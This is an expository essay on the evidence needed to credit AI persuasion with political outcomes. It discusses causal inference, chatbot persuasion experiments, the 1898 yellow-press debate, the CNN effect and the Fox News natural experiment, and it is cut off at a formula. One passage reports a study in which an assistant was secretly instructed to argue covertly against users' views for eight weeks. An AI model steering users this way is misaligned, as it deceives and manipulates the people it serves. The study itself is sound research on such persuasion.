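# How strong evidence must be before crediting AI persuasion with changing political outcomes

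## What has to be true before a message has changed a political result

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do. In politics it takes four main forms: chatbot conversations; emails, posts and ads written by a language model; synthetic audio and video, including deepfakes, which show real people saying things they never said; and automated accounts that pose as ordinary users on social media. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for changing minds with reasons that people can inspect and reject, and treats deception as manipulation. That distinction matters in ethics, but it matters less for political outcomes, meaning collective results such as who wins an election, whether a law passes or whether a country goes to war, because a faked recording and an honest argument can both lose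 a candidate votes.

AI content is now common in elections. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE, 2025) found reported political uses of generative AI in 80% of the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024. Deck (2026) reported that political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 American midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. In September, before the vote, Brumfiel (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the ads would turn out voters. After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported that the ads had not swayed voters. Republicans lost heavily, although Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90% of the AI ads, and James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the cycle, won the Texas Senate race.

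Counting ads or dollars can establish whether AI content was widespread. To tell whether it decided a race or swayed nobody, we need to know what would have happened without it, and the election result alone doesn't show this. The Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. If they had won in a landslide, the ads might still have had no effect.

### Five claims of rising strength

Between "the content existed" and "the content decided the result" lie three further claims, each with its own evidence.

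| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The content existed | Ad archives, databases of incidents, forensic analysis of recordings |
| People received it | Delivery and viewing records, chat logs, surveys of what people saw |
| It changed opinions | A comparison of people who received it with similar people who did not |
| It changed votes or turnout | The same comparison, with recorded behaviour in place of stated opinion |
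| The net change exceeded the margin | An estimate of votes gained minus votes lost, set against the winner's lead |

IPIE's database is good evidence that content existed, but IPIE concedes that the effect on particular elections remains difficult to measure. The existence of content is weak evidence of exposure, meaning that a person received the message, because generative AI makes misleading content cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* points out. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had trouble getting people to talk with a political chatbot even when they advertised on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for doing so. The ad reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, said at least two things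 to the chatbot.

Even people who already use a chatbot may rarely see the message it is meant to deliver. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered an opening. After eight weeks, the subject had never come up for 40% of that group, even though the researchers had added features to the platform to raise it more often.

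Exposure, in turn, does not establish that anyone changed their mind. People have long confused the two. Krugman (1965), an advertising researcher, recalled that after the First World War it was common to assume that "exposure equaled persuasion", so media content became what people studied or condemned. The dispute over whether newspapers caused the war of 1898 depends on the same distinction between what the papers printed and how it affected readers. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views did not shift any further than the other group's.

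A changed opinion also has to last until polling day and then alter what the person does. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot and a video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. The most direct evidence on whether persuasion changes behaviour comes from Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, who had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions and recorded who signed. In the second of their two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Across 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, the effect on attitudes was almost unrelated to the effect on signing (correlation 0.05). Prompting the model to pack in facts about the issue worked best on attitudes and worst on signing.

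This finding weakens any inference from a shift in a survey to a shift in votes. It also means that a message could change an election without changing anyone's opinion, by getting people who already agree to turn out. Hackenburg and colleagues found effects on attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and effects on signing mainly among those who had. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were in a paid study, so the 19.7 points should not be read as an estimate for voting.

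Messages can repel voters as well as attract them, and opponents run campaigns too, so only the net change in votes counts. A message that shifts the gap between two candidates by 5,000 votes can change the winner of a race that would otherwise have been decided by 3,000 votes, but not one that would have been decided by 300,000. Estimates of the net change from experimental results are uncertain because they depend on several more assumptions, including how many voters the message reached and how long its effect lasted.

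### The comparison nobody can observe

A claim that a message changed an opinion, a vote or a result compares what happened with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the message if all else had been the same. Nobody can observe both outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this difficulty its standard name, the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. If a child spends the year on a new arithmetic course, for example, nobody can see what the same child would have scored after a year on the old one, so nobody can observe the effect of the course on that child.

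Holland described two ways round the problem. One is to assume that the subject stays the same over time. A person who flicks a light switch on and off concludes that the switch controls the light because nothing else in the room seems to have changed. The other is to estimate an average effect instead of an individual one, by comparing many cases that received the treatment with many that did not.

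It is hard to isolate the effect of AI content on a national election because each election happens once, and the next has different candidates, a different economy and voters who remember the last. Researchers also cannot randomly assign AI content to a hundred countries and withhold it from a hundred others. Comparing elections that had a lot of it with those that had little is a poor substitute, because campaigns choose where to spend. They tend to attack the opponents they fear, so a candidate targeted by many deepfakes who wins may have been strong from the start, and might have won by more without them.

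Crediting AI with a result also requires choosing what to compare it with because, as Holland insisted, a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. A campaign that had not made its AI ad might have stayed silent, or it might have hired a film crew. Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy. Relative to people who watched an unrelated video, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's video moved it by 0.35. The chatbot persuaded people, but the study detected no advantage over a video that a campaign could have run anyway. Such evidence may support the claim that the campaign's message changed the result without supporting the claim that AI did.

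### What a cause generally does, and what caused one event

Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, distinguish two questions that people confuse in ordinary speech. One is what a cause generally does, which a trial can answer. For example, Ann has a headache and wonders whether an aspirin would cure it. If 30% of people who take aspirin recover within half an hour, compared with 12% of those who do not, Ann should take the aspirin.

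Now suppose Ann took the aspirin and her headache went away. We can't tell from the trial whether the aspirin cured her, because she may be one of the people who would have recovered anyway. The trial only sets limits on the chance that it did. At most 12 of every 30 recoveries among aspirin-takers would have happened without the pill, so the chance that it cured Ann is at least 60%. It could be as high as 100% if aspirin cured some people while prolonging the headaches of others. Adding patients would not eliminate this range, because even a perfect trial never shows what happens to the same person both with and without aspirin.

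With political messages the limits are usually much wider, because the effects are smaller. Suppose a message raises support for a proposal from 50% to 52%, in a trial large enough to make those figures reliable. For a voter who saw the message and supports the proposal, the same reasoning gives a chance of between 4% and 96% that the message caused that support. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) makes the general point that effects measured across a population are not enough by themselves to answer questions about individual cases, and offers a way to narrow the limits by adding assumptions about how the causes are related.

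An election is easier to assess than Ann's case in one respect, because we need to know only how many voters a message moved on balance, not which ones. Multiplying the message's average effect by the number of people reached gives an estimate. But that average comes from other people, another message and another month, often in a setting where no opponent was responding. Applying it to a particular election assumes that the effect carries over, and the election can't be rerun to check. So even excellent evidence that AI messages persuade people gives only a probability that they decided any one race. How high that probability must be depends on how the claim will be used.

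### How experiments measure persuasion

Researchers can't observe the counterfactual, so they estimate it with a comparison group. In random assignment, chance, such as a coin toss, decides who receives a message. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, interest in the news and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. A later difference between them is the persuasion effect, apart from chance variation.

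Suppose a town is to vote on a swimming pool, and researchers send a leaflet in favour to 1,000 voters picked at random and nothing to another 1,000. Afterwards 520 people in the leaflet group support the pool, against 500 in the other. The effect is 2 percentage points, the plain difference between 52% and 50%. (In relative terms support rose by 4%, a figure that sounds bigger and describes the same 20 people.)

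Only 500 of the 1,000 people in the leaflet group opened the envelope. The 2-point difference is the intent-to-treat effect, which counts everyone the researchers meant to reach, including the 500 who threw the leaflet away. If an unopened leaflet has no effect, all 20 extra supporters were among the 500 who read it, and the effect on readers was 4 points. Comparing readers with non-readers would have been a mistake, because people who already wanted a pool were probably more likely to open the envelope.

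Chance could easily have produced a gap of 20 people. The pool's 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data, runs from roughly −2.4 to 6.4 points, so the leaflet may have helped a good deal, done nothing or backfired. The method for calculating such intervals captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. Narrowing the range to within one point of the estimate would take about 20,000 people in each group. A one-point shift can matter in an election, but few experiments are large enough to detect it.

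Studies also ask their questions on different scales, so researchers compare effects using the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread. If townspeople rate the pool from 0 to 100 with an SD of 25, a leaflet that raises the average rating by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 SD.

Three designs supply most of the evidence. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to see a message or hold a conversation inside a questionnaire, so exposure is guaranteed and the result measures the effect on people the message reaches. A field experiment also assigns people at random, but they may meet or ignore the message in ordinary life. In a natural experiment, researchers look for differences in exposure that arose by accident, such as when hills blocked a radio signal from some villages but not others. The comparison depends on the assumption that the hills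 were otherwise unrelated to the villagers' politics. Natural experiments can use real votes on a large scale, which survey experiments almost never do.

Velez and colleagues used two of these designs in one sample and got very different estimates. The field experiment was the eight weeks of covert argument. At the end, some participants whose assistants had not been instructed to argue covertly had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in a survey experiment. The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, intent to treat. Assignment to it raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points, and dividing the effect by that increase gives about 0.07 SD for the people it reached. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD.

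When the results are recast as a hypothetical ballot on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9) and the covert campaign by 1 point (interval −1.6 to 3.7). The covert campaign's interval includes zero, but it also includes gains of 3 points, more than enough to reverse a close race if they held across a whole electorate. Velez and colleagues call the covert effect modest but accept that effects of its size could matter in a close election.

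## Historical records: did newspapers cause the war of 1898?

Historians cannot run experiments on past wars, so they rely on dated records such as newspapers, letters, diaries and speeches. The 1898 war between the United States and Spain has produced a long dispute over how much such records can prove about the media's influence. In the popular version, two New York publishers, William Randolph Hearst of the *Journal* and Joseph Pulitzer of the *World*, brought the war about with lurid and often false stories about Spanish rule in Cuba. Critics called their style, with its banner headlines, large drawings and anonymous sources, "yellow journalism". Politicians still cite the story. In *Hearst, Ted Cruz, and the myth of war-mongering ‘yellow journalism’*, the journalism scholar W. Joseph Campbell (2018) reports that Senator Ted Cruz used it that year to suggest that Facebook and its peers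 had more power than Hearst did.

### From the Cuban revolt to the declaration of war

Cuban rebels rose against Spain on 24 February 1895, after a world depression and new American duties on sugar had ruined the island's economy, according to American Heritage. Spain sent as many as 200,000 troops. General Valeriano Weyler, who took command in 1896, tried to cut the rebels off from support by forcing country people into garrison towns, a policy the Spanish called reconcentration. Tens of thousands died there of hunger and disease. Many Americans sympathised with the rebels, but the government stayed neutral. William McKinley, who became president on 4 March 1897, kept to that policy. In his first annual message to Congress, on 6 December, he declined to send troops or recognise the rebels.

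On 9 February 1898 the *Journal* published a private letter in which the Spanish minister in Washington, Enrique Dupuy de Lôme, disparaged McKinley. On 15 February an explosion destroyed the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour and killed 266 men. In March a naval court of inquiry reported that an underwater mine had probably set off the explosion, but could not establish who had laid it. Investigators still disagree about the cause. A private study in the 1970s favoured a coal bunker fire, and a computer simulation in 1998 found new support for the mine explanation. On 11 April McKinley asked Congress for authority to intervene in Cuba, and on 25 April the United States declared war. The war lasted 114 days and left the United States in control of Cuba, Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines.

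### How the case against Hearst and Pulitzer grew

The most famous piece of evidence is an exchange of telegrams. Hearst had sent the artist Frederic Remington to Cuba in January 1897. Remington supposedly cabled that everything was quiet, there would be no war and he wanted to come home. Hearst supposedly replied, "You furnish the pictures, and I'll furnish the war." Nobody has ever found the telegrams. The only source for the story is a 1901 memoir by the *Journal* correspondent James Creelman, who meant it as praise for Hearst.

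Campbell (2000) argues in *Not Likely Sent* that the exchange between Remington and Hearst probably never took place. Creelman was in Europe at the time, so he must have heard about it secondhand, and he never explained how. Spanish censors in Havana were so strict that American correspondents often sent their copy to Florida by boat. The censors were unlikely to pass a publisher's promise to start a war, and Weyler would have gained by publicising it. Richard Harding Davis, the reporter who travelled with Remington, gave several reasons in his letters for the artist's departure, and a lack of war was not among them. The *Journal*'s editorials that month predicted that the rebels would win on their own and did not campaign for American intervention.

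Campbell also argues that it would have made no sense for Hearst to promise a war because Cuba already had one. This argument is weaker because Creelman wrote that Remington was to stay until "the war began", which must mean a war between the United States and Spain. The editorials are better evidence because they suggest that Hearst was not seeking that war.

Even if the telegram were found, it would prove only that Hearst wanted a war thirteen months before the *Maine* exploded, not that his newspapers caused one. When the war came, the *Journal* ran the headline "How Do You Like the Journal's War?", and in September 1898 Hearst wrote that newspapers "declare wars", a line that opens *Let's make war*, an essay on the American entry into the conflict. These boasts don't settle the question either, because a publisher had good reason to make them whether or not they were true. By 1902, Campbell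 notes, the *Journal*'s editors scoffed at the idea that they had stirred up the war for profit, because paper had become more expensive, advertising had fallen and covering the conflict had cost more than $750,000. Their denial was also self-serving, and a loss afterward is weak evidence of what Hearst expected beforehand.

Hilton's *The Spanish-American War of 1898*, a review of how historians have treated the press and public opinion, lists two classic American accounts, Joseph Wisan's 1934 study of the Cuban crisis in the New York press and Wilkerson's *Public Opinion and the Spanish-American War* (1932). Both inferred the newspapers' influence largely from what the papers printed.

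Wilkerson began with the rivalry between the *World* and the *Journal*, whose circulations each passed 800,000 by early 1898, then traced how their stories spread across the country. The *Chicago Tribune* bought material from both papers, Hearst's *San Francisco Examiner* received the same service as the *Journal*, and the Associated Press, a news cooperative, could pass its members' reports to other members. He argued that after the *Maine* disaster, faked and exaggerated dispatches stunned the public, and a belligerent Congress pushed a hesitant administration to propose war. He concluded that the press had played a large part, but he thought the label "Hearst's War" unjust because Pulitzer had led the way and several other big newspapers had joined in.

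Wilkerson's book documents well how stories from New York newspapers spread, but not how they affected readers. He took most of his material from newspaper files, which show what editors printed, and he admitted that he had trouble measuring public opinion. He also reprinted evidence that alarming coverage need not alarm its readers. In March 1898 *The Nation*, a weekly that despised the yellow press, remarked on how calmly people read those papers' front pages, and wrote of the new journalism, "The louder it shrieks, the less attention is paid to it." Neither one hostile editor's impression nor the headlines can settle what millions of readers felt.

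### A route from the page to the White House

On his website, Media Myth Alert, Campbell argues that no mechanism turned the content of the yellow newspapers into policy and military action. If the newspapers had fomented the war, he argues, their influence should appear in policymakers' private papers and reminiscences. Yet he found almost no sign of it in the diaries of Cabinet officers or the private letters of diplomats. When officials mentioned the yellow press at all, they treated it as a nuisance.

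Campbell adds that Hearst owned three newspapers in a country with more than 2,000 dailies, and that small-town editors often condemned or ignored the New York reports. He blames the war on a diplomatic deadlock. The rebels would accept nothing short of independence, Spain would not grant it, and the United States lost patience with a humanitarian disaster 90 miles from its coast. He quotes the historian Ivan Musicant's judgment that reconcentration did more to bring on the war than anything else Spain could have done. Newspapers are still part of this explanation, since most Americans can only have learned about the camps from news reports, but it gives more weight to true stories than to invented ones.

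Piero Gleijeses, who drew on 41 newspapers, asked why the war took so long to start. By December 1897 the papers had been covering Cuba heavily for nearly three years, and McKinley still chose neutrality. That delay is hard to explain if the press pushed the government into war.

Richard Hamilton, in *President McKinley, War and Empire*, tested what he called the story of the "aroused public". In that story, a newspaper circulation war in New York leads to sensational reports, which stir up a public clamour that overwhelms Congress and the administration, and McKinley gives way after the *Maine* explodes. Hamilton reviewed the existing studies of press content, added new material and concluded that partisan politics and the work of a skilful Cuban pressure group decided the matter instead.

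That group, the Junta, makes it harder to tell whether newspapers influenced politicians. It published its own papers, planted reporters at newspapers in New Orleans and Washington, and briefed the press in New York every afternoon at four (John Maxwell Hamilton, 2019, *In a battle for readers, two media barons sparked a war*). If the same lobby works on editors and politicians, their positions will tend to shift together even if neither influences the other.

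John Maxwell Hamilton also gives evidence that Campbell goes too far in flatly denying that newspapers had a mechanism for influencing policy. McKinley read newspapers for two hours each morning, and his secretary said that a special news digest helped to reveal "the drift of public sentiment". Correspondents testified to Congress about Spanish abuses, newspapers reported the testimony, and legislators repeated the stories to their constituents. One of these witnesses, Frederick Lawrence of the *Journal*, was notorious for faking stories and passed on what the insurgents told him. Wilkerson describes a smaller episode in which newspaper pressure seems to have influenced the government. After Spain jailed the *World* correspondent Sylvester Scovel in early 1897, the paper printed a daily count of his days in prison, the Senate asked the Secretary of State to insist on his rights, and Spain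 released him after about a month.

Freeing one reporter is a much smaller effect than starting a war, but newspapers could influence the government through Congress. Campbell, however, relies on documents from the Cabinet and the diplomatic service.

### Did editors lead their readers or follow them?

If the papers and the public grew more warlike together, editors may have persuaded readers. Or readers who already wanted war may have bought the papers that agreed with them, and editors were responding to demand. This would be reverse causation, where the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Hilton complains that many historians cannot raise the issue because they use "press" and "public opinion" as synonyms and treat a single newspaper as the voice of a nation.

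Simundson (1972), in *The Yellow Press on the Prairie*, read the editorials on Cuba in the surviving files of South Dakota's thirteen daily newspapers, from McKinley's inauguration to his message of 11 April 1898. The papers divided by party. Populist and Democratic editors attacked McKinley as weak, even though the Populists supposedly opposed militarism, because returning prosperity had deprived them of their old issues and Cuba gave them a new one. Republican editors defended him with vague promises of action, then abandoned him when peace became unpopular with voters.

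New York newspapers seem to have had little influence on the opinions of South Dakota's editors. Only one of the state's papers regularly copied editorials from elsewhere. Editors knew that the yellow papers printed fake stories, and some rebuked them for it. Only one South Dakota daily immediately blamed Spain for the sinking of the *Maine*, while at least five considered that it might have been an accident. Within two weeks, though, the editors of six papers thought war was probable, including three who had earlier supported the president.

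At least among the Republicans, editors seem to have followed public opinion rather than led it, since they abandoned their own party's president because voters already disliked his policy. One reason for caution is that Simundson studied editorials, while Wilkerson's argument rests on news reports. South Dakota editors could scorn Hearst's opinions and still print wild claims as fact. The *Black Hills Daily Times* reported that yellow fever was killing 6,000 Spanish soldiers a day, a rate that would have wiped out the army in under five weeks. Readers who believed such figures may have pushed their editors towards war.

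It is also hard to know what voters thought, because scientific opinion polls did not exist and the evidence that peace had become unpopular comes largely from the editors themselves. The *World* polled every congressional district on Cuba and presented the result as public opinion, but Wilkerson judged that far too few people replied, and that perhaps only those with strong feelings did.

Private documents can be better evidence. Whitelaw Reid, who owned the *New York Tribune*, told his managing editor that it would be unwise for them to be "the last persons to assent" to war. He had little reason to pretend in an instruction to his own staff, so this is good evidence that one important owner was following others, though we can't tell from the remark whether he was following his readers or his competitors.

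Public statements by politicians deserve less trust. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had long wanted intervention, wrote that public sentiment "drove Congress forward" to war. The Spanish prime minister, Práxedes Sagasta, said that his government had merely followed "the imperious current of opinion". Both men, whose remarks Hilton quotes together, had an obvious motive for saying that the people had left them no choice.

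### The revision of the revisionists

By the early 2000s, Campbell and other critics had done much to clear the yellow press of blame for the war. In *An enabling environment*, Hamilton, Coleman and colleagues (2006) set out to "revise the revisionists" with quantitative research. They took their method from agenda-setting research, which asks whether the issues the media cover most become the ones the public thinks most important. Researchers normally rank issues by amount of coverage and compare that with a ranking by how many survey respondents call each issue important. If the rankings match, and especially if changes in coverage come first, they infer that the media influenced the public. There were no surveys to use for 1898, so the team reconstructed public opinion from historical evidence, which they describe as a first for this kind of research.

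Their finding falls between the two older positions. The yellow press did not start the war, but sensational and conservative newspapers together created "an enabling environment" for war. Hamilton's later article suggests that coverage was heavy outside New York. In the seven months before the war, the conservative *Los Angeles Times* carried almost ten Cuba-related items a day and the *Chicago Tribune* more than six. This weakens one of Campbell's arguments, because provincial editors' refusal to take their lead from Hearst matters less if they were covering Cuba heavily anyway.

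The method has serious limits here. Agenda-setting measures attention, and a reader could think Cuba was the most important issue of the day and still oppose a war. Reconstructed opinion is also a poor substitute for a survey, because editors, politicians and activists created most of the surviving records, and people who left no record may have thought differently. There is also no good comparison group of Americans who missed the coverage, because the wire services carried Cuban news to nearly every paper in the country. In Rwanda almost a century later, hills kept radio propaganda out of some villages, so researchers could compare them with villages that received it.

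"Enabling environment" is also hard to test. At its weakest, the phrase means that the country was paying attention to Cuba when it went to war there, which nobody doubts. As a causal claim, it means that war would have been less likely after the *Maine* exploded if the coverage had been sparser or more sober. The finding is compatible with that claim, but we can't tell from it how much less likely war would have been.

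### Two tests for a single case

Political scientists call Campbell's kind of reasoning process tracing. The researcher examines a single case by working out what evidence each rival explanation would have left behind, and then looks for it. Evidence is useful if it would be much more likely under one explanation than under another.

A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. For example, a suspect who committed a murder in London must have been there that day. Failing the test greatly weakens the claim, but passing it proves little, since millions of other people were in London too. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very unlikely unless the claim were true, such as the suspect standing over the body with the weapon. Finding such evidence nearly proves the claim, but not finding it means little, because most murderers are not caught that way.

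Campbell's search of the officials' papers is a hoop test, and its strength depends on how likely the papers were to mention the press if the claim were true. As an invented example, suppose the yellow press directly swayed officials in 50 of 100 cases like this one. Suppose also that officials' papers would show some trace of this influence in 45 of those 50 cases, and a similar trace by chance in 15 of the other 50. The papers would then show no trace in 5 cases where the press swayed officials and 35 where it didn't. Finding no trace would therefore lower the probability of direct influence from 50% to 5 in 40, or about 12%.

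The newspapers could also have influenced the war indirectly, by stirring up voters who pressed their congressmen, who in turn pressed the president. A Cabinet officer who felt that pressure would write about Congress or the public mood, and might never mention the *Journal*. If officials' papers would mention the press in only 25 of the 50 true cases, finding no mention leaves the probability at 25 in 60, or about 42%. The lack of any mention therefore makes it very unlikely that officials took their cue from Hearst, but only slightly lowers the probability that his newspapers influenced the war through the public.

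For the indirect claim to be true, newspapers had to reach large numbers of people, and their coverage had to come before the pressure on McKinley. Both conditions were met, but we would expect the same if the press had simply reported an important story to an already sympathetic country, so this does little to support the claim. The theory that coverage alone was enough to force a war fails because McKinley held out for so long.

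Creelman's telegram, long treated as the smoking gun, is probably fictional, and even if real it would show only what Hearst intended. Stronger evidence would be a letter in which McKinley told a friend that he could have kept the peace if the newspapers had not made it impossible, or letters from congressmen explaining that particular stories had changed their votes. The accounts on either side of the dispute quote no such letters. That should not count for much against the claim that newspapers caused the war, because presidents rarely write such things down.

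Historical records are most useful when a few identifiable people made a decision and left papers. Elections are much harder to study this way. In Romania's 2024 presidential election, which a court annulled, millions of people decided in private, and no archive records why each voted as they did.

### Somalia and the "CNN effect"

Almost a century later, people made a similar claim about television. In December 1992 American troops landed in Somalia to protect food deliveries during a famine. Some commentators said that pictures of starving children had forced the government to act, and people began to speak of a "CNN effect", named after the 24-hour news channel. The milder versions of the claim are that television changes governments' priorities or rushes their decisions. The most controversial version, as American Foreign Relations' *Television* describes it, is that television forces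 governments to act. The retired diplomat George Kennan expressed that view in his diary at the time.

Researchers could test this claim in a way that is difficult for 1898, by comparing the dates of broadcasts with the dates of official acts. Jonathan Mermin did this in a 1997 article on television news and the Somali intervention. ABC broadcast a long feature on Somalia on 22 July 1992. On the same day Senator Nancy Kassebaum, the senior Republican on the Senate's Africa subcommittee, who had just returned from Somalia, criticised the administration's policy in testimony to a House committee. According to CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, she testified first and began a media campaign that evening, which included the ABC feature. Mermin concluded that if television inspired the intervention, it did so under the influence of officials and legislators who had worked to publicise the crisis.

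Robinson (2001), in *Operation Restore Hope and the Illusion of a News Media Driven Intervention*, examined the later decision to send ground troops. Significant media attention followed the decision, and journalists framed the story in a way that built support for it. Coverage that came after the decision cannot have caused it, though it may have made the policy easier to sustain. Robinson had earlier complained, in *The News Media and Intervention* (2000), that research had produced no "clear and non-anecdotal evidence" that coverage of suffering drives governments to intervene.

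Television may still have mattered, despite the timing. Kassebaum sought out the cameras because she expected them to help, and an American embassy official in Kenya called her trip and testimony a turning point partly because they brought sustained media attention. Television may let a legislator move a president she could not have moved otherwise. But the dates rule out the simpler story that journalists found a famine Washington was ignoring and shamed it into action.

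A similar check on 1898 is less conclusive. Politicians took an interest in Cuba before the *Maine* sank and before Hearst's campaign of 1898. The Republican platform of 1896 supported Cuban independence, and late that year the Senate was considering a resolution that urged the outgoing president, Grover Cleveland, to help end the war in Cuba. But by then the papers had been covering the revolt for well over a year. The press and politicians were responding to the same revolt, and often to each other, so no single date shows which one led.

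### Which claims about the press survive

Hearst did not arrange the war. Campbell has discredited most of the evidence that he promised to, and such a promise would not have shown that he had the power to do it. The claim that the yellow papers dictated policy to McKinley's Cabinet is not much stronger. Campbell also says that no serious historian of the period believes Hearst brought America into the war. Historians of Spain seem less settled on the question. Hilton found that most Spanish authors still at least partly blamed the yellow press for McKinley's decision. Others in Hilton's review hold that McKinley's government wanted to intervene and used the newspapers to justify it, which would reverse the usual account.

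The milder claim is that newspapers made an existing quarrel worse. The Library of Congress' *The Spanish American War and the Yellow Press* (2024) makes roughly this claim. It describes the yellow press as inflaming a dispute that began over a mysterious explosion, though the dispute was already three years old when the *Maine* exploded. Although the headline of Hamilton's 2019 article credits the two publishers with sparking the war, Hamilton similarly argues that the press amplified impulses it had not generated, and that conservative papers, magazines and book publishers did so too.

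Whether this milder claim is right depends on the comparison. The press surely mattered if the alternative is that Americans heard nothing from Cuba, because they could not have been outraged by camps they did not know about. Hearst might have made little difference if Americans would still have had the *World*, the *Sun*, the *Herald* and the Associated Press without him. Those who blame yellow journalism usually have a third comparison in mind, with a press that reported the same events soberly.

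The naval inquiry is a problem for the claim that exaggerated reporting caused the war. Two days after the *Maine* exploded, the *Journal* printed a drawing of the ship with a mine beneath it, without good evidence. Six weeks later the Navy's own experts also concluded that a mine had probably destroyed the ship. Even a sober newspaper would have had to print that finding, about a ship that sank in a harbour under Spanish control, and McKinley would still have faced an angry Congress with an election due that autumn. Exaggeration may have brought the war sooner or made it harder to avoid, but nobody has shown whether it did.

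## Surveys and natural experiments on newspapers, radio and television

Historians can only guess what newspaper readers thought in 1898, but by 1940 researchers could ask them. During that year's presidential campaign, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, of Columbia University's Office of Radio Research, studied 2,400 voters in Erie County, Ohio. Out of the Question's *Classic Media Studies from the 1930s and ‘40s (A Sampling)* describes the project as a new kind of voting study. The study was a panel, meaning interviewers returned to the same people, so the researchers could see which individuals had changed their minds as well as whether the county had shifted.

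### Erie County and "minimal effects"

The three researchers distinguished between activating voters' existing leanings, reinforcing choices voters had already made, and converting voters to the other side. Conversion was rare. The researchers also concluded that many voters picked up campaign arguments from other people. This idea grew into the theory of the "two-step flow", in which media messages reach a few opinion leaders, who pass them on in their own words.

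These findings fed a view that scholars later called "minimal effects", which holds that the media mostly confirm what people already think. Gitlin, in *Media Sociology*, attacked this view, which he called the field's dominant paradigm since the Second World War. He said that its search for short-term, measurable effects on individuals led to the conclusion that the media matter little in forming public opinion. Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, note the narrower criticism that generalisations from one Ohio county in 1940 may not hold elsewhere.

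The Erie study also had no comparison group, because everyone in the county lived through the same campaign. Suppose a Republican was drifting towards Roosevelt in August and a radio speech stopped the drift. That voter would give interviewers the same answer in May and November and seem unaffected by the campaign, though enough such voters could decide an election.

The study could also easily have missed a half-point shift in the vote, because a survey of 2,400 people has a margin of error of about 2 points. A half-point shift is minimal by most standards, but shifts of that size have decided presidential elections.

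### Why viewers' votes prove little

People tend to choose media that already suit them, a habit called selective exposure. Comparing how different audiences vote, the simplest kind of evidence, is therefore almost useless for measuring persuasion.

*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) reports that in 2000, 37.5% of people who had watched the cable channel Fox News in the past week called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else. Fox may have made its viewers more Republican, or Republicans may have been more likely to watch Fox. The audiences of CNN and CNBC were also disproportionately Republican. Few people would argue that CNN made its viewers Republican, so Republicans may have watched more cable news in general.

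Fox viewers were also older, more often male and more likely to say they voted. Researchers can adjust for traits like these, but not fully for whatever drew a person to the channel, which is often the political leaning they are trying to explain. Natural experiments can avoid this problem.

### Fox News and the cable companies

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996. Cable systems then had room for a limited number of channels, and most towns had a single cable company, so Fox had to persuade each company to carry it, often in place of another channel. Some agreed years before others. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought an early adopter, offered Fox in 32.5% of the towns it served, while Adelphia, which had signed late, offered it in 7.5%. Neighbouring towns could therefore differ in access because of a business deal that their voters had no part in.

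DellaVigna and Kaplan collected voting records for 9,256 towns in 28 states. They compared how much the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns that had gained Fox News and in towns that had not. Comparing changes removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as one having always been more conservative. The Republican share grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the Fox News towns.

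The main threat to this result is that cable companies may have added Fox where voters were already moving to the right. If so, the towns that later got Fox should have been drifting towards the Republicans before the channel existed. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no such drift between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996. They also found that, after allowing for geography and cable system features, Fox towns resembled the others in demographics and past voting. Some households in the comparison towns received Fox by satellite, which would make the estimate too small.

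An earlier draft of the same paper found no effect. Reasonable changes in data or method can hide effects of half a point, so a single estimate deserves some caution. However, a later analysis of cable news with new data found an effect of about the same size.

Fox News seems to have shifted voters' general outlook more than their view of one candidate, since Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which the channel did not cover directly. Part of the presidential effect came from turnout, particularly among conservatives in Democratic-leaning districts. A panel survey that looked only for voters who switched sides would have missed them.

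Only about 35% of households could get Fox, so DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated its national effect at 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or 200,000 votes, and judged that it was probably decisive in 2000. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 6 million. An effect in Florida a tenth the size of their national estimate would have been enough. But with a margin that small, many other things were decisive in the same sense, including the design of one county's ballot.

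### From vote share to persuasion rate

A shift of 0.4 points across a town sounds trivial, but most people in the town never watched the channel. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, compare studies by estimating how many people changed their behaviour out of those who received a message and were not already doing what it asked. They call this the persuasion rate:

persuasion rate = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

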